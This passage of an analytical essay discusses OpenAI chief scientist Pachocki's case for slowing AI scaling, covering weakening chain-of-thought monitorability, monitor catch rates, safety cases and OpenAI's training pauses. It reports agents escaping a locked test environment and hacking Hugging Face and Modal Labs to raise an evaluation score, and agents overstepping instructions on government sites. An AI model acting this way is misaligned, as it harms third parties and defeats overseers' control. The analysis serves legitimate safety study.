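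Pachocki's list may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, points out that he doesn't discuss changes in how companies design their models, or that training data now contains many descriptions of laboratories reading chains of thought. According to a follow-up, *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not to Astra's design or direct pressure on its chain of thought.

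If a design choice or a set of documents were the cause, the laboratory could change it and carry on, but if capability itself is the cause, every company that builds a comparable model will have the same problem. Pachocki thinks the problem may be solvable. He hopes to find training methods that keep the chain of thought readable, and to combine it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity.

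### From generalisation to a limit on scaling

Pachocki's case for slowing down starts from generalisation, which is how a model applies its training to new situations. In April he said that OpenAI could mostly control how its models behaved in the kinds of situation it trained them for. He worried about which values would guide a model in unfamiliar situations or once it became much smarter.

In the essay, Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what people ask) from value alignment (whether it acts on sound principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict). He cares most about value alignment in the long run, but neither of the main ways to train for it is robust. A company can reward a model for following written principles, but this works only if the training covers enough situations. It can also build on the good behaviour a model has picked up from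 human text, but intensive training towards difficult goals may then teach the model to bend its principles to reach them.

Pachocki cites the summer's main incident as his example of rewarded principles failing to carry over. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one boundary by not tricking people into helping them, but in other ways went well beyond what they were supposed to do.

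A good theory of generalisation would let researchers predict such failures, but Pachocki says no satisfactory theory exists and one is unlikely soon without the help of more powerful AI. A laboratory therefore has to test its alignment methods by watching what its models do. He thinks the ability to do this is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves. If that ability weakens while models get stronger, a laboratory has less reason to believe its next model will be safe, and should hold back until it has more reason to. He expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important limit on AI progress.

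Some invented numbers show how that limit could work. A laboratory's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95% of these cases misses one every two days. If its catch rate falls to 70%, it misses three a day, six times as many. To get back to one miss every two days, the laboratory would have to cut its agents' work to about 1,700 tasks a day or make them misbehave a sixth as often.

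Better alignment could make up for some of this. Pachocki writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz would prefer a more precise statement, such as that a model shows about 50% less misaligned behaviour in typical tasks. Even with that improvement, the imaginary laboratory would miss three times as many cases as it did originally. The improvement would also be hard to confirm, because when the catch rate falls from 95% to 70%, the laboratory records seven cases a day instead of 9.5, and its agents appear to misbehave 26% less even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

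Someone could accept all of this and still want to keep scaling, as long as agents are confined tightly enough that a missed case does little harm. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a similar position from Anthropic, which said its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But confinement gets harder as models get better at breaking out of computer systems, and an automated researcher would be of little use without access to code, experiments and chips.

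Pachocki also doesn't say how much confidence is enough. He warns about scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", which leaves OpenAI free to continue for now. He proposes turning companies' own policies into widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Whoever writes those rules would have to decide how much confidence to require.

### Whether the case for continuing is circular

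Pachocki's main argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems. After that, defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent protections against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

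He also argues that safety research has mostly advanced alongside AI in general. Training on people's ratings of answers was key to the early assistants, and there would be no chains of thought to monitor without reasoning models. He wants increasingly automated research to produce more advances like these, which is one reason OpenAI is building the automated researcher it plans for 2028.

Kahn wrote in Fortune that the argument is circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He found it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki also endorses slowing down.

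The argument from defence assumes that other people will build or misuse dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does, which is a claim about the world, so the argument is not strictly circular. If the claim is true, a laboratory that stopped would leave defenders with older models than their attackers have. But OpenAI can use its existing models to secure critical systems. The need for much smarter ones depends on how quickly the attackers' models improve, and they would improve more slowly if all the leading laboratories slowed down together. Defence is therefore a good reason not to fall far behind, but it does little to justify going as fast as possible. Pachocki more or less accepts this, since he says that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness and asks governments to coordinate.

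Kahn's objection is stronger against automated safety research, where a laboratory would use AI that it can't fully check to invent better ways of checking AI. Such research could still work, because checking an idea can be much easier than having it, as computer-checked proofs in mathematics show. But a new alignment method is harder to check than a proof, because it has to work on future models in situations that nobody has tested. For instance, the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found worked less well at production scale. Good judgment about safety is also among the hardest skills to measure, so current training will probably improve it slowly.

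His answer is to proceed in stages, keeping people involved and building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for gradually more capable AIs. Researchers would then depend on a system only a little more capable than the ones they already had good reason to trust. This breaks the circle if the check at each stage is reliable. But if five independent checks each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 59% (0.9⁵). Slowing down would give researchers time to improve each check, so the two parts of Pachocki's position are more consistent than Kahn suggests.

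The plan still depends on OpenAI stopping when a check fails, and Pachocki doesn't say what result would make it stop. Mowshowitz calls the essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major laboratory. He considers automated alignment research the worst possible plan, but admits that it may be the only one the world will accept. He wants OpenAI to turn its promises about slowing down into binding commitments under laws such as SB 53, California's AI safety law. That would make it harder for OpenAI to ignore a bad result, though it would not solve the technical problem.

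### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI has published data on its own slowdown, which began on 20 July when it temporarily shut down its training service because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The service provided containers, separate environments in which agents can run code. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, although some work resumed under stronger controls.

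On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved the model's work into higher-security research environments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. The restriction was therefore based on what the model might be able to do.

In the following week, OpenAI reports, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as the Astra class (0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172). Out of every 100 GPUs in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the change was roughly this:

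| Models | Before the restriction | In the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra-class work lost about 15 GPUs in every 100, and other work gained about 13. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) concludes that the computing power moved to other work rather than stopping, even inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

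The restriction kept a potentially dangerous model in a secure place, as intended, but did little to reduce the total amount of training. Whether it slowed OpenAI's progress depends on what the other experiments were for, which the GPU figures don't show. If researchers used smaller models to test methods that they could later apply to Astra, the company may have lost very little time. If they used the smaller models to study safety, the change may even have helped.

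One week at one company is also weak evidence. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so the allocation to other models might have risen anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and matches what researchers told it.

The total fell sharply in July, when OpenAI restricted a service that many training runs shared. In August it restricted one class of models, and researchers found other uses for most of the chips. A rule meant to slow AI development as a whole would therefore probably have to cover all of a laboratory's large training runs, or its total computing power, instead of its most worrying model.

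Switching models doesn't avoid safeguards that apply to every run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing power that parts of its training need. At that rate, the same chips can do about 83% as much of that training in the same time (1 / 1.2), and a ten-week run takes 12 weeks. The slowdown is real, but small compared with how quickly the models have been improving.

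OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its large frontier reinforcement-learning run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had been reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Pachocki had said he expected repeated pauses like these, though each one followed an incident rather than preventing it.

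### Slowing down together

The same substitution can happen between companies. If one laboratory slows down, its customers and staff can move to a rival, and the field may hardly slow. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but adds that he doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for researchers collectively.

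In July Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed it, including Amodei. The statement didn't commit any company to slow down. By mid-August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, though Axios reported that both had delayed or limited some releases. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios.

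The US government has shown little interest in requiring a slowdown. Condon reports that in September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In his essay, Pachocki asks for something much closer to a slowdown.

### An automated laboratory and the people who control it

Near the end of the April interview, Effron asked what society was thinking about too little. Pachocki answered that a very small number of people could control a laboratory or company that can automate most of its work. Even without robots, such an organisation could be extremely powerful with only a couple of people in it. He regarded its governance as a new problem with no obvious solution, and expected that policymakers would also have to deal with job losses and the concentration of wealth.

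In September he repeated the concern, writing that "a few people operating a large computer" would be able to carry out projects that once took thousands of experts. A project that needs that many experts depends on their cooperation. Some of them can refuse to take part, warn outsiders or resign, and it is hard to keep a dangerous plan secret from all of them. Agents that do the same work may not provide these checks.

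Better monitoring might not help with this. It can show whether agents are doing what their owners want, but if the owners want something harmful, agents that obey them perfectly make matters worse. The value alignment Pachocki describes might offer some protection, because a model with sound principles could refuse. But the same few people would decide how to train the model, and could train those principles out of it. The outside auditors he proposes could guard against this only if they examined who directs an automated laboratory and for what purpose, as well as whether its models are safe.
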